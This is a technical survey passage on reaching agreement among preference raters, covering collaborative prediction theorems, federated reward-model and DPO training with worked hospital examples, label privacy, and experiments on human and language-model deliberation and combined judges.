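The outcome used to check the predictions could be a user's later choice between two responses. It could also be a held-out label, which a developer could get by asking someone outside the protocol to compare the responses, then reveal once the raters have agreed. The outcome can be a fraction, such as 0.8 if four of five people on a panel prefer the first response. Both raters have to see the outcome, so it cannot be confidential. Some outcomes are never observed. For example, if a chatbot withholds an answer, nobody learns whether that answer would have done harm.

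The choice of outcome also sets the objective. If the outcome is what users pick, the raters learn to predict users' choices, including any preference for long responses. A clinic that considers a popular reply dangerous will lose accuracy by announcing a low number. Its medical knowledge affects the result only to the extent that it helps predict what users pick.

The argument for convergence fails without a shared outcome. Suppose hospital A's clinicians approve of 80% of blunt replies to patients and hospital B's approve of 20%, and each hospital measures its predictions against its own clinicians' labels. A can announce 0.8 and B 0.2 forever, and both will be perfectly calibrated. Each of B's messages raises the average squared error against A's labels by 0.36, and each of A's lowers it by the same amount, so the conversation makes no progress.

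The raters could try to produce an outcome themselves. If the outcome were their final agreed prediction, they could announce 0.5 for every case and always be right. A majority vote is harder to exploit, but a rater in the minority would then have to predict the vote instead of reporting its own judgement. The vote would be the aggregation rule, and the protocol would only help the raters forecast its result.

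### Matching a predictor trained on the pooled data

A rater can satisfy conversation calibration without using its private data. If both raters had announced 0.5 in all 40 cases in the table, they would have been perfectly calibrated and would have agreed at once. The conversion method has the same weakness because its routines use only past outcomes, not information about the case itself.

*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets a more demanding goal, which is for two raters who exchange only predictions to be as accurate as a predictor trained on both raters' data. This is not always possible. Suppose each rater holds one random bit, and the outcome is 1 if the bits differ. Each rater can only announce 1/2, so neither learns anything from the other, as in the earlier case of the adult's and child's doses.

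Their guarantee compares the raters with a chosen set of joint prediction rules, which can use both raters' data. Each rater also has a set of rules that use only its own data. Instead of conversation calibration, they require *no conversation swap regret*. This means that when we group cases by the other rater's last message and the rater's reply, the rater's predictions in each group must have a squared error no higher than that of any rule in its own set. This implies conversation calibration if the rater's rules include all constant predictions, and it requires the rater to keep using its data throughout the conversation.

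The sets of rules must also satisfy a *weak-learning condition*. Whenever some joint rule has a squared error at least γ lower than that of the best constant prediction, one rater must have a rule of its own whose squared error is at least w(γ) lower than the constant's. The function w increases with γ and can be much smaller than γ, but the condition must hold for every distribution of cases.

This is enough because no joint rule can do better than the predictions the raters agree on. In the cases where they agree on 0.7, for example, neither rater has a rule that would do better than 0.7, since neither has swap regret. If a joint rule could do better than the best constant, then by the weak-learning condition one of the raters would also have a rule that could, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to every other value they agree on. The example with two bits fails the condition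 because the joint rule is perfect but neither bit is useful alone.

The condition does hold when the joint rules are additive, meaning each is the sum of a function of A's data and a function of B's data. Each rater's set of functions must also be bounded and contain scaled-down versions of its members. Linear rules with bounded coefficients are the main example. If the sum is correlated with the outcome, at least one of the two parts supplies half or more of that correlation, and a scaled-down version of that part, by itself, predicts better than the constant. If C is the largest value a part can take, w(γ) = γ²/(16C²). With C = 1, a joint improvement of 0.1 guarantees one rater an improvement of only 0.0006, and Collina and colleagues prove that the quadratic dependence on γ cannot be avoided.

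In the painkiller case, with all four states equally likely, the best additive rule gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1. It is off by only 0.1 in each state, so matching it would be worthwhile. An additive rule is useless where one fact reverses the meaning of another, for example when an adult's dose is right for an adult but wrong for a child. Preference data probably contain both kinds of case.

The raters have to converse even if they use linear rules. Suppose B's data are a true signal plus noise, and A's data are the noise alone. A's best first prediction is a constant, so no formula that combines the two first predictions can recover the signal. But after B announces a high value, A can tell whether noise inflated it and correct the prediction.

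The raters exchange a fixed number of messages, K, even if they agree sooner, because the proof requires a single round in which they are close on most cases. If they stopped early, the final predictions would come from different rounds in different cases. For ideal raters with linear rules, the bound on the excess squared error shrinks only in proportion to K^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many messages.

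In another version, the raters learn from a fixed set of training cases with known outcomes and then exchange predictions about new cases, which must come from the same distribution. A developer would then not need to buy a label for every case. Collina and colleagues assume that both raters are honest. They leave experiments and protection against a rater that manipulates the result to future work.

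According to *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons et al., 2026), the weak-learning condition is stricter than it needs to be. The paper proves that whenever the condition holds, some short protocol reaches any attainable level of utility, using a number of bits that does not depend on how much private data the raters have. The converse is false, because in the example with two bits the condition fails even though A could send its bit and B would know the outcome. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a nearly optimal protocol whenever a short one exists, although the protocol it finds can be exponentially longer than the shortest. The algorithm needs the joint distribution of the raters' private data as input, so the raters would again have to share a prior.

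## Fitting one reward model without pooling the preference data

Raters with enough comparisons to train a model can send parameter updates instead of predictions about individual cases. In this approach, called federated learning, a server averages the updates into one reward model, and the comparisons stay with the raters. Federated learning does not require a common prior or revealed outcomes, because every rater receives the same parameters regardless of its beliefs.

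### One round of federated averaging

*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg). Each round, the server sends its current parameters to all the raters or to a random sample of them. Each of these raters takes several gradient steps, small changes to the parameters that make its own recorded choices more probable under the model, and returns the result. The server takes a weighted average of the returned parameters and starts the next round from it.

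The size of a step depends on the probability the model gave to the raters' choices. Let σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) be the Bradley-Terry function, and let m be the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Each comparison moves the parameters in the direction that raises m, with a weight proportional to 1 − σ(m), the probability the model gave to the opposite choice.

### Two hospitals and one parameter

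Suppose two hospitals compare blunt and gentle replies to patients. Hospital A has 300 comparisons, and its clinicians chose the blunt reply in 70% of them. Hospital B has 100, and its clinicians chose the blunt reply in 2%. The reward model has a single parameter θ, the reward of a blunt reply, and gives every gentle reply a reward of 0. It therefore predicts that clinicians choose the blunt reply with probability σ(θ).

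Using only their own data, A would fit θ = 0.85 and B would fit θ = −3.89. A developer with all 400 comparisons would count 212 wins for the blunt reply, or 53%, and fit θ = 0.12.

If p is a hospital's own share of blunt choices and η is the step size, one gradient step changes θ to θ + η[p − σ(θ)]. Suppose each hospital takes one step per round and the server averages the results, weighting them three to one by amount of data. The average is θ + η[0.53 − σ(θ)], the same step the developer would take with the pooled data, so training stops at 53% in both cases.

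With more local steps between averages, training settles somewhere else. These are the results for η = 1.

| Local steps per round | Blunt replies win, according to the final model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 20 | 49% |
| 100 | 43% |
| until each hospital fits its own data | 42% |

After one local step, each hospital's message reflects the gap between its percentage and the model's. After many steps, the message is close to the hospital's own best θ, a log-odds that becomes extreme when the choices are nearly unanimous. B's best θ of −3.89 is more than four times the magnitude of A's 0.85, so B outweighs A even though A has three times as much data. If B's clinicians had never chosen a blunt reply, no finite θ would fit best, and every extra local step would increase B's influence. Developers use local steps to reduce communication, and Wu and colleagues take 30 per round, but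 here the number of steps determines which reply the model favours.

The weights matter as much. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) defines the federated objective as the sum of each rater's average loss, so every rater counts equally. With equal weights and one local step, the two hospitals would end at 36% instead of 53%.

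Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, bounds the effect of local steps for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. With N raters, R rounds and E local steps per round, the average squared gradient of the joint loss is at most

2(ℓ₀ − ℓ*)/(ηER) + 2Lηζ²/N + 8L²η²Eκ².

Here ℓ₀ − ℓ* is how far the loss starts above its minimum, L is an upper bound on the curvature, ζ² measures the noise from sampling comparisons, and κ² measures how much the raters' gradients differ. More rounds reduce only the first term. The last term grows with the number of local steps and with how much the raters' preferences differ. A developer can reduce it by taking smaller steps or fewer of them between averages, but either choice makes the first term larger for the same number of rounds. The bound is loose, since the last term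 is positive even for E = 1, where the two hospitals reach the pooled answer exactly. A small gradient shows only that training has nearly stopped, and the policy may still be far from the best one. The proof covers log-linear policies, not neural networks.

Jiang also states a lower bound of order Eκ²/S, where S is the number of raters sampled per round, and concludes that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. That bound cannot hold indefinitely, because his own upper bounds go to zero with small enough steps and enough rounds.

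### FedRLHF

*FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the reward functions private and averages only the policies. Rater k trains its copy of the policy on the reward R_k = R_k⁰ + λH_k, where R_k⁰ comes from the task, H_k is human feedback that never leaves the rater, and λ sets how much the feedback counts. The server gives each rater's update the same weight. All raters receive one shared policy every round, but they keep their own rewards and can keep locally adapted policies too, so they never agree on how good a response is.

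The convergence proof assumes smooth objectives, bounded gradients with bounded noise, and feedback no larger than H_max. It also assumes the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can vanish only at the best policy. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for reinforcement learning. After T rounds with N raters, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

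(L/μT) × (initial shortfall) + (G² + s²)/(2μN) + (L/μ)λH_max,

where G bounds the gradients, s² is their noise and μ comes from the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. The first term shrinks with more rounds, the second only with more raters, and the third with neither. The third term makes the guarantee weaker the more the feedback counts. To come within 0.1 of the best reward when μ/L is 0.1, λH_max could be only about 0.01, ignoring constants, so the theorem is strongest where human preferences hardly matter.

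Fan and colleagues tested the method with simulated feedback. In one task, ten users of the film-rating site MovieLens jointly trained a model to predict who would give a film at least four stars. Accuracy rose from 63% to 78% in five rounds, but the rank correlation between the model's predictions and each user's ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.61. In a second task, five simulated review sites trained the small language model GPT-2 to write film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human raters. The average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 and exceeded that of centralized training after roughly 1,500 samples. The comparison with centralized training used only one random seed.

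### FedBis and FedBiscuit

Wu and colleagues share the preference model itself. In their first method, FedBis, the raters train a *binary selector*, which reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. It needs less memory to train than a reward model, which has to process the two responses separately. It is also weaker, because it can prefer the first of three responses to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, which no set of rewards could reproduce.

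After the last round, the server has its language model write several responses to each of its own prompts, uses the selector to label pairs of them, and trains the language model on these labels with DPO. FedBiscuit, the second method, uses three or five selectors and takes their majority vote. Each rater reports how well each selector predicts the rater's held-out comparisons, and the server assigns the rater to the selector that predicts them best, while keeping the groups equal in size. Neither method gives each rater a personal selector. Wu and colleagues support both methods with experiments but give no convergence theorem.

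The experiment on summarizing Reddit posts used an existing dataset, split among its 53 original annotators. An automatic judge compared summaries by Gemma-2B, a small language model, with human-written ones and preferred the model's in 67% of cases before training. FedBis raised this to 87%, and FedBiscuit with the same type of selector reached 78%. Federated DPO on the annotators' own comparisons lowered it to 49%, perhaps because those comparisons concerned texts unlike Gemma's own.

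On question answering with 200 simulated raters, the LLaMA-2-7B model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 4.8% to 5.3% with FedBis and 5.6% with FedBiscuit. Each figure has a reported uncertainty of about 0.3 points, so the gap between the two methods may be due to chance. Wu and colleagues think grouping did not help with summaries because the annotators for that task had met from time to time to agree on standards. If so, their discussions had resolved some of the disagreement before any algorithm averaged it.

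### Shared training, personal reward models

Park and colleagues point out that even with pooled data, a developer has to choose between a shared reward model, which is biased if raters differ, and personal models, each with few comparisons to learn from. They compromise by using one representation of responses for all raters and giving each rater a short list of weights on it.

In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that plain averaging can produce a similar division of labour. They simulated 40 raters in four equal groups who wanted elementary or PhD-level answers, with or without humour. The averaged reward model predicted 50.4% of choices, which is about chance. After each rater took ten gradient steps on its own comparisons, average accuracy rose to 93.5%. A model trained on the pooled data reached only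 52.2% after the same ten steps.

Kim and colleagues explain that averaging mostly cancels the raters' opposing preferences about humour. All raters have to detect whether an answer is humorous, so their updates reinforce that ability, but the updates conflict on whether humour is good. The averaged model can therefore distinguish humorous answers from others but barely favours either kind. Its typical reward gap was about 2.4, compared with 16 for the pooled model, so a few local steps could reverse it.

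Unequal group sizes weaken the effect. With groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 raters, the averaged model's wrong answers had reward gaps of about 27, and its accuracy was 62% after ten local steps. Sampling the groups equally restored accuracy to 92%. Kim and colleagues' method, FedGD, samples them equally without knowing the groups, by letting each rater join whichever of several trial models best fits its data. Doubling the number of rounds to 400 also brought plain averaging to 91%, so the imbalance mainly slows training.

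On real comparisons from 34 annotators, FedGD did only slightly better than plain averaging. FedGD reached 64.4% after 240 local steps and plain averaging reached 63.0%, with one random seed. Plain averaging started at 61%, well above chance, which suggests that real annotators conflict much less than the simulated groups did.

In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), each rater trains its own reward model, and the raters together train a router. The router sends each case to the model it estimates to be most capable, rather than averaging the models, and the policy learns from the chosen model's scores. This preserves expertise, but when two raters want different things, the router settles the conflict by choosing one rater's model.

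A rater can also be a panel. *Efficient Federated RLHF via Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization* (2026) uses one-bit feedback, the majority vote of a panel whose members all have the same preferences. If each member prefers the first response with probability 0.7, a panel of 11 prefers it with probability 0.92. Fitting a reward model to these votes as if they were individual choices would give a reward gap of 2.5 instead of 0.85. The paper avoids this error by not specifying how votes relate to rewards.

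### Fitting without a server

In Jiang's second method, each rater takes a gradient step on its own comparisons and averages its parameters with those of its neighbours in a network. The averaging weights are symmetric, so no rater counts for more than another in the long run. Each round of averaging multiplies the remaining differences between raters' parameters by at most ρ, the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix.

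For five raters in a ring who give equal weight to themselves and their two neighbours, ρ is 0.54, and one or two rounds halve any difference. For 50 raters in a ring, ρ is 0.995, and halving a difference can take about 130 rounds. If the raters' data differ and the step size is fixed, new gradient steps keep moving neighbours' models apart, so the models end up close but not identical.

DPO measures rewards relative to a reference policy, which adds a complication. *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (2026) compares pooled, server-based and serverless training with five simulated raters. Three hold mostly comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and two hold mostly Reddit votes. In one version, the server replaces the reference with the current shared policy every four rounds. This keeps the raters' references identical but lets the policy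 move further from the original model. If fully fitting a 73% preference with β = 1 multiplies the odds of a response by e, five fits with a new reference each time multiply them by e⁵, or about 148. To track how far raters drift apart, the paper measures distance from the average model when there is a server and from one rater's model when there isn't. Distances from one rater's model are usually larger, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

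### What messages reveal

Raters can reveal their private data through the estimates they announce, even if they never share the data. In the painkiller case, the pharmacist announces 0.7 for a correct dose and 0.1 for a wrong one, so a single exact estimate identifies the pharmacist's private group of states. The same happens whenever a rater's estimate differs from group to group. Rounding helps by giving several groups the same message, but it also removes information that the listener could have used.

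Model updates can reveal more. If the server starts the two hospitals at θ = 0 and each takes one step with η = 1, A returns 0.20 and B returns −0.48. The server can add 0.5 to each number to get the share of cases in which that hospital's clinicians chose the blunt reply, which is 70% at A and 2% at B.

An update based on one comparison can expose that comparison. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of three features of a response: its length in hundreds of words, whether it recommends a drug, and whether it mentions religion. With all weights at zero and η = 0.1, a gradient step changes the weights by 0.05 times the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' features. If a rater returns (0.10, 0, −0.05), the server can divide by 0.05 to get (2, 0, −1). The chosen response was therefore 200 words longer than the rejected one and, unlike it, did not mention religion. A batch of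 many comparisons mixes these differences, and large networks make the calculation harder, but neither guarantees privacy. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that preventing such inference requires additional measures.

The survey *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) identifies the label as the main source of leakage, because it reveals how an individual case ended. It also suggests an exchange with much smaller messages, in which a coordinator proposes a scoring rubric, and each rater tests it against private outcomes and returns only the scores.

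### Randomizing the labels

*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can infer about one record, whatever method they use. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, apply it to the label, meaning which of two responses a rater preferred. Let D and D′ be datasets that differ in one label. A randomized procedure M is label-private with budget b and slack c if, for every set S of possible outputs,

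Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ exp(b) × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + c.

A smaller b means more privacy. With b = 0.1 and no slack, changing one label can make any output at most about 11% more likely.

Raters who trust nobody with their labels can use *randomized response*, a survey technique from 1965. Each rater reports the true label with probability exp(b)/(1 + exp(b)) and otherwise reports the opposite label. For b = 1, 73% of the reports are true, and for b = 0.1, only 52.5%. Nobody can tell whether a particular report is true, but anyone who knows b can calculate the original share of a label from its reported share. With b = 1, hospital A's 70% would appear as about 59%.

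Fitting the reward model needs a similar correction. Chowdhury and colleagues first analyse the obvious approach, which puts the probability of a false report into the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Their error bound for it holds only if b exceeds a threshold that depends on how large rewards can be. They then construct a loss function that cancels the effect of false reports for any b above zero. For a reward that is a weighted sum of d features, fitted to n comparisons, the error is on the order of

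[(exp(b) + 1)/(exp(b) − 1)] × √(d/n).

Without privacy, the error is on the order of √(d/n). Privacy multiplies this by 2.2 when b = 1 and by 20 when b = 0.1, so keeping the same error bound takes about five times as many comparisons in the first case and 400 times as many in the second. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that no estimator based on such privately reported labels can improve on this order, apart from a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward.

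Raters with few labels and clear preferences can lose the most precision. With 100 true labels, the standard error of hospital B's 2% estimate is 1.4 percentage points. With b = 1, it rises to nearly 10 points.

A trusted party that sees the true labels can add noise once, to the fitting procedure. The extra error is then on the order of 1/(bn), times a factor that depends on d, while randomized response adds about √(d/n)/(exp(b) − 1). Quadrupling the data cuts the extra error to a quarter with a trusted party, but only to half with randomized response. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 synthetic comparisons, Chowdhury and colleagues found the same ordering, with the lowest error for no privacy, then the trusted party, then randomized response. A hospital could act as the trusted party for its own clinicians, but n would then count only that hospital's comparisons.

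Randomized labels stay protected no matter how many training rounds use them, whereas a rater that adds fresh noise to every update uses more of its privacy budget each round. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) applies the same principle to a single dataset. It uses the whole budget on the reward model, then derives the policy from that model without further privacy loss.

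Chowdhury and colleagues use label privacy, which protects only the labels and treats prompts and responses as public. In a hospital, the patient's conversation is usually more sensitive than the clinician's verdict on it. The guarantee also covers only one label at a time. For 100 labels from one clinician, the factor exp(b) becomes exp(100b), which does little to hide a consistent opinion.

### The same model without the same opinion

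After one round of federated averaging, the two hospitals hold identical parameters. If each used the shared model's outputs as its reward estimates, they would meet the agreement criterion exactly, with both tolerances at zero. But with one local step per round, the final model favours blunt replies. The server replaces B's model with this one even though B's clinicians chose the gentle reply in 98 of their 100 comparisons and have been given no reason to change their minds.

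Raters who agree because they have learned from each other should still agree after the exchange ends. Aaronson's raters would keep their final estimates because each has already taken the other's message into account, and in calibrated prediction a rater changes its estimate because past outcomes showed that the old one was wrong. Kim and colleagues' raters, however, returned to their own preferences within ten gradient steps. A developer could test for this difference by letting each rater train a copy of the shared model a little longer on its own data and measuring how far the copies move apart. The copies will also move a little because each rater's sample is limited, so the developer would have to compare the movement with what chance alone would produce.

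If the hospitals differ only by chance, averaging gives each one a better estimate than it could make alone, because the errors in small samples partly cancel. If they want different things, the average is a compromise that depends on the weights and the number of local steps.

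## Experiments in which human raters or model judges confer

The convergence theorems require that participants share an objective, report honestly, interpret messages correctly, and either have compatible priors or see outcomes revealed. Experiments on people and language models usually meet only some of these conditions.

No study seems to have directly tested convergence on preference data, by having people compare model responses, discuss their choices and then judge the same responses again. Padmakumar and colleagues report a "consensus" of three annotators on 150 pairs of responses, but it is only the average of their guesses about how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The closest evidence comes from other labelling tasks.

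### Annotators who discuss their labels

In *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), two annotators independently judged whether a context note written for one social media post also applied to another. They agreed on 138 of 186 pairs, or 74%, and settled the other 48 by discussion. In 13 of those, an annotator had misread the post or overlooked a word. In 14, they differed over whether the post made a factual claim or only gave an opinion. The remaining 21 involved unclear subjects or dates, or differences in interpretation and background knowledge.

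The annotators had a common objective, and one sometimes noticed or knew something the other didn't, so an exchange could help, as the theorems suggest. One message is enough to correct a misreading, for example. Both annotators had judged the note applicable in 117 pairs, and the final count was 135. If they left the agreed labels alone, they judged the note applicable in only 18 of the 48 disputed pairs, so the final labels weren't a simple compromise. But the procedure required a single label for each pair, so the study doesn't show whether both annotators were persuaded.

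Sometimes only one side can revise its labels. For *DeliChess* (2026), a collection of group discussions about chess puzzles, 12 trainee annotators each labelled 34 utterances, then saw reference labels and revised their own. Their average agreement with the reference rose from 65% to 92%. The paper warns that the 92% figure measures how readily the trainees responded to the reference, not how well independent annotators agree. The reference labels were fixed, so this network is not strongly connected, and the trainees and the reference could agree only on those labels.

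In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), groups of two or three annotators discussed why their ratings differed and wrote guidelines to make the question more precise for later annotators. The researchers added five guidelines to a task about toxicity and six to one about word similarity. The discussion thus helped define the objective, which the theorems take as given.

A study of how conferring changes raters' preferences would need a control group that doesn't confer, because people also change their choices on their own. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. When they had first found one response only slightly better, their choices were so inconsistent that the researchers excluded such comparisons when testing models.

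### Groups that have to decide

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) comes closer to the theorems' setting. Groups of three had to choose the best candidate, but each member had only part of the information. The study compared 46 groups without help, 46 in which a language model assisted members individually, and 46 in which it addressed the whole group. Groups shared the most information about the best candidate when the model addressed everyone, but in half of those groups, at most one member ended up with all the facts that made this candidate exceptional.

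These groups had private data and a common objective, but their messages were incomplete. An ideal rater's estimate reflects every relevant fact the rater knows. People in a conversation choose which facts to mention, and a fact nobody mentions may never affect the decision.

The members of a group may also want different things, and the theorems do not predict convergence when they do. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decided how to allocate money to charities. One experiment varied which language model facilitated the discussion, and another varied the facilitator's strategy. There was no significant effect on consensus in either experiment, although participants preferred having a facilitator.

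### Statements that a divided group can accept

A group can also look for a statement that everyone can accept without changing their mind. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write such statements. More than 70% of the time, people preferred its statements to those from models that had only been prompted for the task. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the input, those members were more likely to dissent. The statements therefore depended on what individuals had written, but a person's approval of a statement is weak evidence that their opinion changed.

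In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) also measured opinions. They tested a system called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member wrote an opinion in private. A language model drafted candidate group statements, and a personalised reward model predicted how each member would rank them. A ranked-choice voting rule then used the predicted rankings to pick a winning statement. The members ranked the statements they received, criticised the winner in private, and ranked revised statements.

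To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups, each with a member who acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. In three further samples, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time. They might have preferred the revision because they had put more effort into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revisions ignored the critiques. Members ranked revisions higher when they used the critiques.

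Tessler and colleagues also found that people's opinions converged after mediated deliberation, but not when they exchanged opinions directly. The study measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group that agreed and disagreed with a position, so an even split scored zero. If one member of a group split three to two joins the majority, this gap rises from 20 to 60 percentage points.

This result is surprising if convergence comes from pooling information, because people who read one another's opinions receive every message, while the machine's users see only a summary that a model has selected for its appeal. Perhaps a well-written summary makes the arguments easier to understand, or perhaps people move towards a text that seems to represent the group's view. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, it doesn't meet the theorems' conditions, because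 questions of public policy involve values as well as facts, and the participants had no common prior or revealed outcome.

Support for the majority position grew during deliberation. However, a later account, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave the minority more than its share. Training a model on the statements would therefore give it a different balance of views from training it on the members' final opinions.

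The original team reproduced its main results with a demographically representative British sample, which is useful but isn't an independent replication. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine does not inform its users and only looks for common ground between people who are already informed. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two objections to the goal itself. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of target, training data and aggregation method builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández's objection applies equally to a reward model fitted to several raters' preferences.

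### Language models that confer

Language models can follow a protocol much like the ones in the theorems. In *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* (2024), several models label an item. If they disagree, each sees every model's label and reasoning, then labels the item again. They stop when they agree or after two rounds of discussion.

Models may agree too easily for their agreement to be informative. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) ran 362 debates between copies of a small Llama model with a neutral moderator. Most ended with similar positions, although nobody had told the models to seek consensus. In debates of seven rounds, the similarity of the final positions averaged 0.892. Copies of one model nearly share a prior, which the theorems require them to share, but the experiment doesn't show that they changed their positions because they had learned something.

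Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, and replaced each person with a language-model agent that started from that person's answer. Between 24% and 57% of the human groups reached full consensus, depending on how Shao counted people who said little or nothing. When Shao compared submitted answers in 98 of the groups, the agents' rate of full consensus was higher than the people's by 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. The gaps were almost the same in 45 groups matched for participation.

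Consensus among the agents did not correlate with accuracy. They shared an objective, since the puzzle has a correct answer, but they also had the same information about it, so an agent's answer could only give the others evidence of how it had reasoned. The theorems assume perfect reasoners, who would all have solved the puzzle before discussing it.

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), groups of people, some of which included AI agents, repeatedly described abstract shapes, and the researchers measured how similar the final descriptions were. Average similarity was 0.695 in groups of people alone and 8% higher when one participant in eight was an AI agent. With intermediate shares of agents, neither side fully adapted to the other and consensus fell. Groups with a high share of agents reached about as much consensus as groups with a low share, but the people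 had moved towards the agents' descriptions rather than the reverse. The shapes had no correct description, so the groups were settling on a convention rather than estimating an objective.

### Combining judges that never exchange messages

Developers more often combine model judges' verdicts without letting the judges confer. In *From Individual to Common*, Yin and Shi (2026) had GPT-4o write two responses to each of 10,000 open-ended prompts, so that the responses differed little in quality. Two reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, preferred the same response in 63% of pairs, against 50% expected by chance. Yin and Shi trained a two-billion-parameter language model on only the pairs where the reward models agreed and compared it with models trained on other labels. Each score below is the average of the win rates on two chat benchmarks.

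| Training labels | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 42.60 |
| Random | 10,000 | 46.36 |
| ArmoRM, reduced set | about 6,000 | 51.95 |
| Skywork, reduced set | about 6,000 | 52.13 |
| Pairs on which both agree | about 6,000 | 55.86 |
| Agreed pairs, with random labels for the rest | 10,000 | 54.62 |
| ArmoRM | 10,000 | 54.65 |
| Skywork | 10,000 | 56.40 |

For the same amount of data, agreed labels were better than either judge's own. This could be because judges who make independent errors are more likely to be right when they agree. For example, if each pair has a better response and each judge is right 76% of the time, they agree on 64% of pairs and are right on 91% of those. Real reward models share some errors, so the true gain is probably smaller, and some pairs may have no better response.

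The disputed pairs helped little. ArmoRM's labels for them led to nearly the same score as random labels, and Skywork's labels raised the score by only half a point compared with leaving the pairs out. The consensus model's advantage also depends on which model judges the results. On AlpacaEval 2, one of the benchmarks, it beat the full Skywork model 52.2% to 48.2% when a Qwen model was the judge, but lost 51.4% to 52.8% when a Llama model was.

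The AlpacaEval 2 score fell as more judges were required to agree, from 52.2% with two judges to 50.8% with three and 46.7% with four. The number of pairs also fell, from 6,300 to 4,000 and 3,000, which could explain the decline. The method keeps only the pairs on which the judges already agree. None of the convergence theorems applies, because no judge receives another's verdict or revises its own.

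Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Reward Design for Enhancing Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning*, combine specialists instead. In their method, Collaborative Reward Modeling, separate evaluators score qualities such as correctness, format and repetition, and a central aggregator combines the scores into one reward. At its core is a weighted sum,

R = αR_accuracy + βR_similarity + γR_format + δR_steps − ηR_repetition,

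where similarity compares the response with a reference answer, and the developers tune the weights by trial.

They trained a model with half a billion parameters on 3,800 maths examples. It solved 19.6% of the school maths problems in GSM8K after ordinary reinforcement learning, 22.2% with two evaluators, 22.9% with three and 29.9% with four. The results on RewardBench, a test of preference judgements, were mixed. With four evaluators, the model scored 0.610 on reasoning and 0.527 on safety, compared with 0.659 and 0.553 after ordinary training. The lower safety score does not support the paper's claim that the method preserves safety.

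In Collaborative Reward Modeling, the evaluators have different objectives and send their scores only to the aggregator, so the method meets neither the shared-objective condition nor the exchange condition. For example, a differing score for accuracy is no reason to change the score for format.

### Exchanging beliefs in a distributed search

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that revise their beliefs after every exchange. Four agents start in the corners of a 2,500-cell grid and search for a hidden target. Each sees only the 25 cells around it and moves towards the cell it considers most likely to hold the target. A run succeeds if enough agents reach the target within 200 steps.

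The researchers compared four protocols, measuring each agent's uncertainty as entropy in nats. Entropy is zero when an agent is certain and about 7.8 when all 2,500 cells are equally likely. These are the results over 1,000 runs per protocol when two agents must reach the target and no messages are lost or delayed.

| Protocol | What each agent sends | Disagreement | Belief on the true cell | Successful runs | Messages per run |
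|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | nothing | 0.419 | 0.29 | 37% | 0 |
| Best guess | its most likely cell and its entropy, at every step | 0.004 | 0.33 | 36% | 1,895 |
| Beliefs | its five most likely cells with their probabilities, and its entropy, at every step | 0.006 | 0.66 | 64% | 1,510 |
| Gated beliefs | the same, but only once its entropy has changed by at least 0.2 nats since its last message | 0.044 | 0.70 | 71% | 20 |

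Disagreement is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the beliefs of pairs of agents, which is 0 for identical beliefs and at most 0.693. When agents sent their best guesses, disagreement fell by 99%, but the average probability on the true cell rose only from 0.29 to 0.33. Sending beliefs removed almost as much disagreement and doubled the probability on the true cell. Sending gated beliefs left about ten times as much disagreement as sending best guesses, but it brought the agents closest to the truth.

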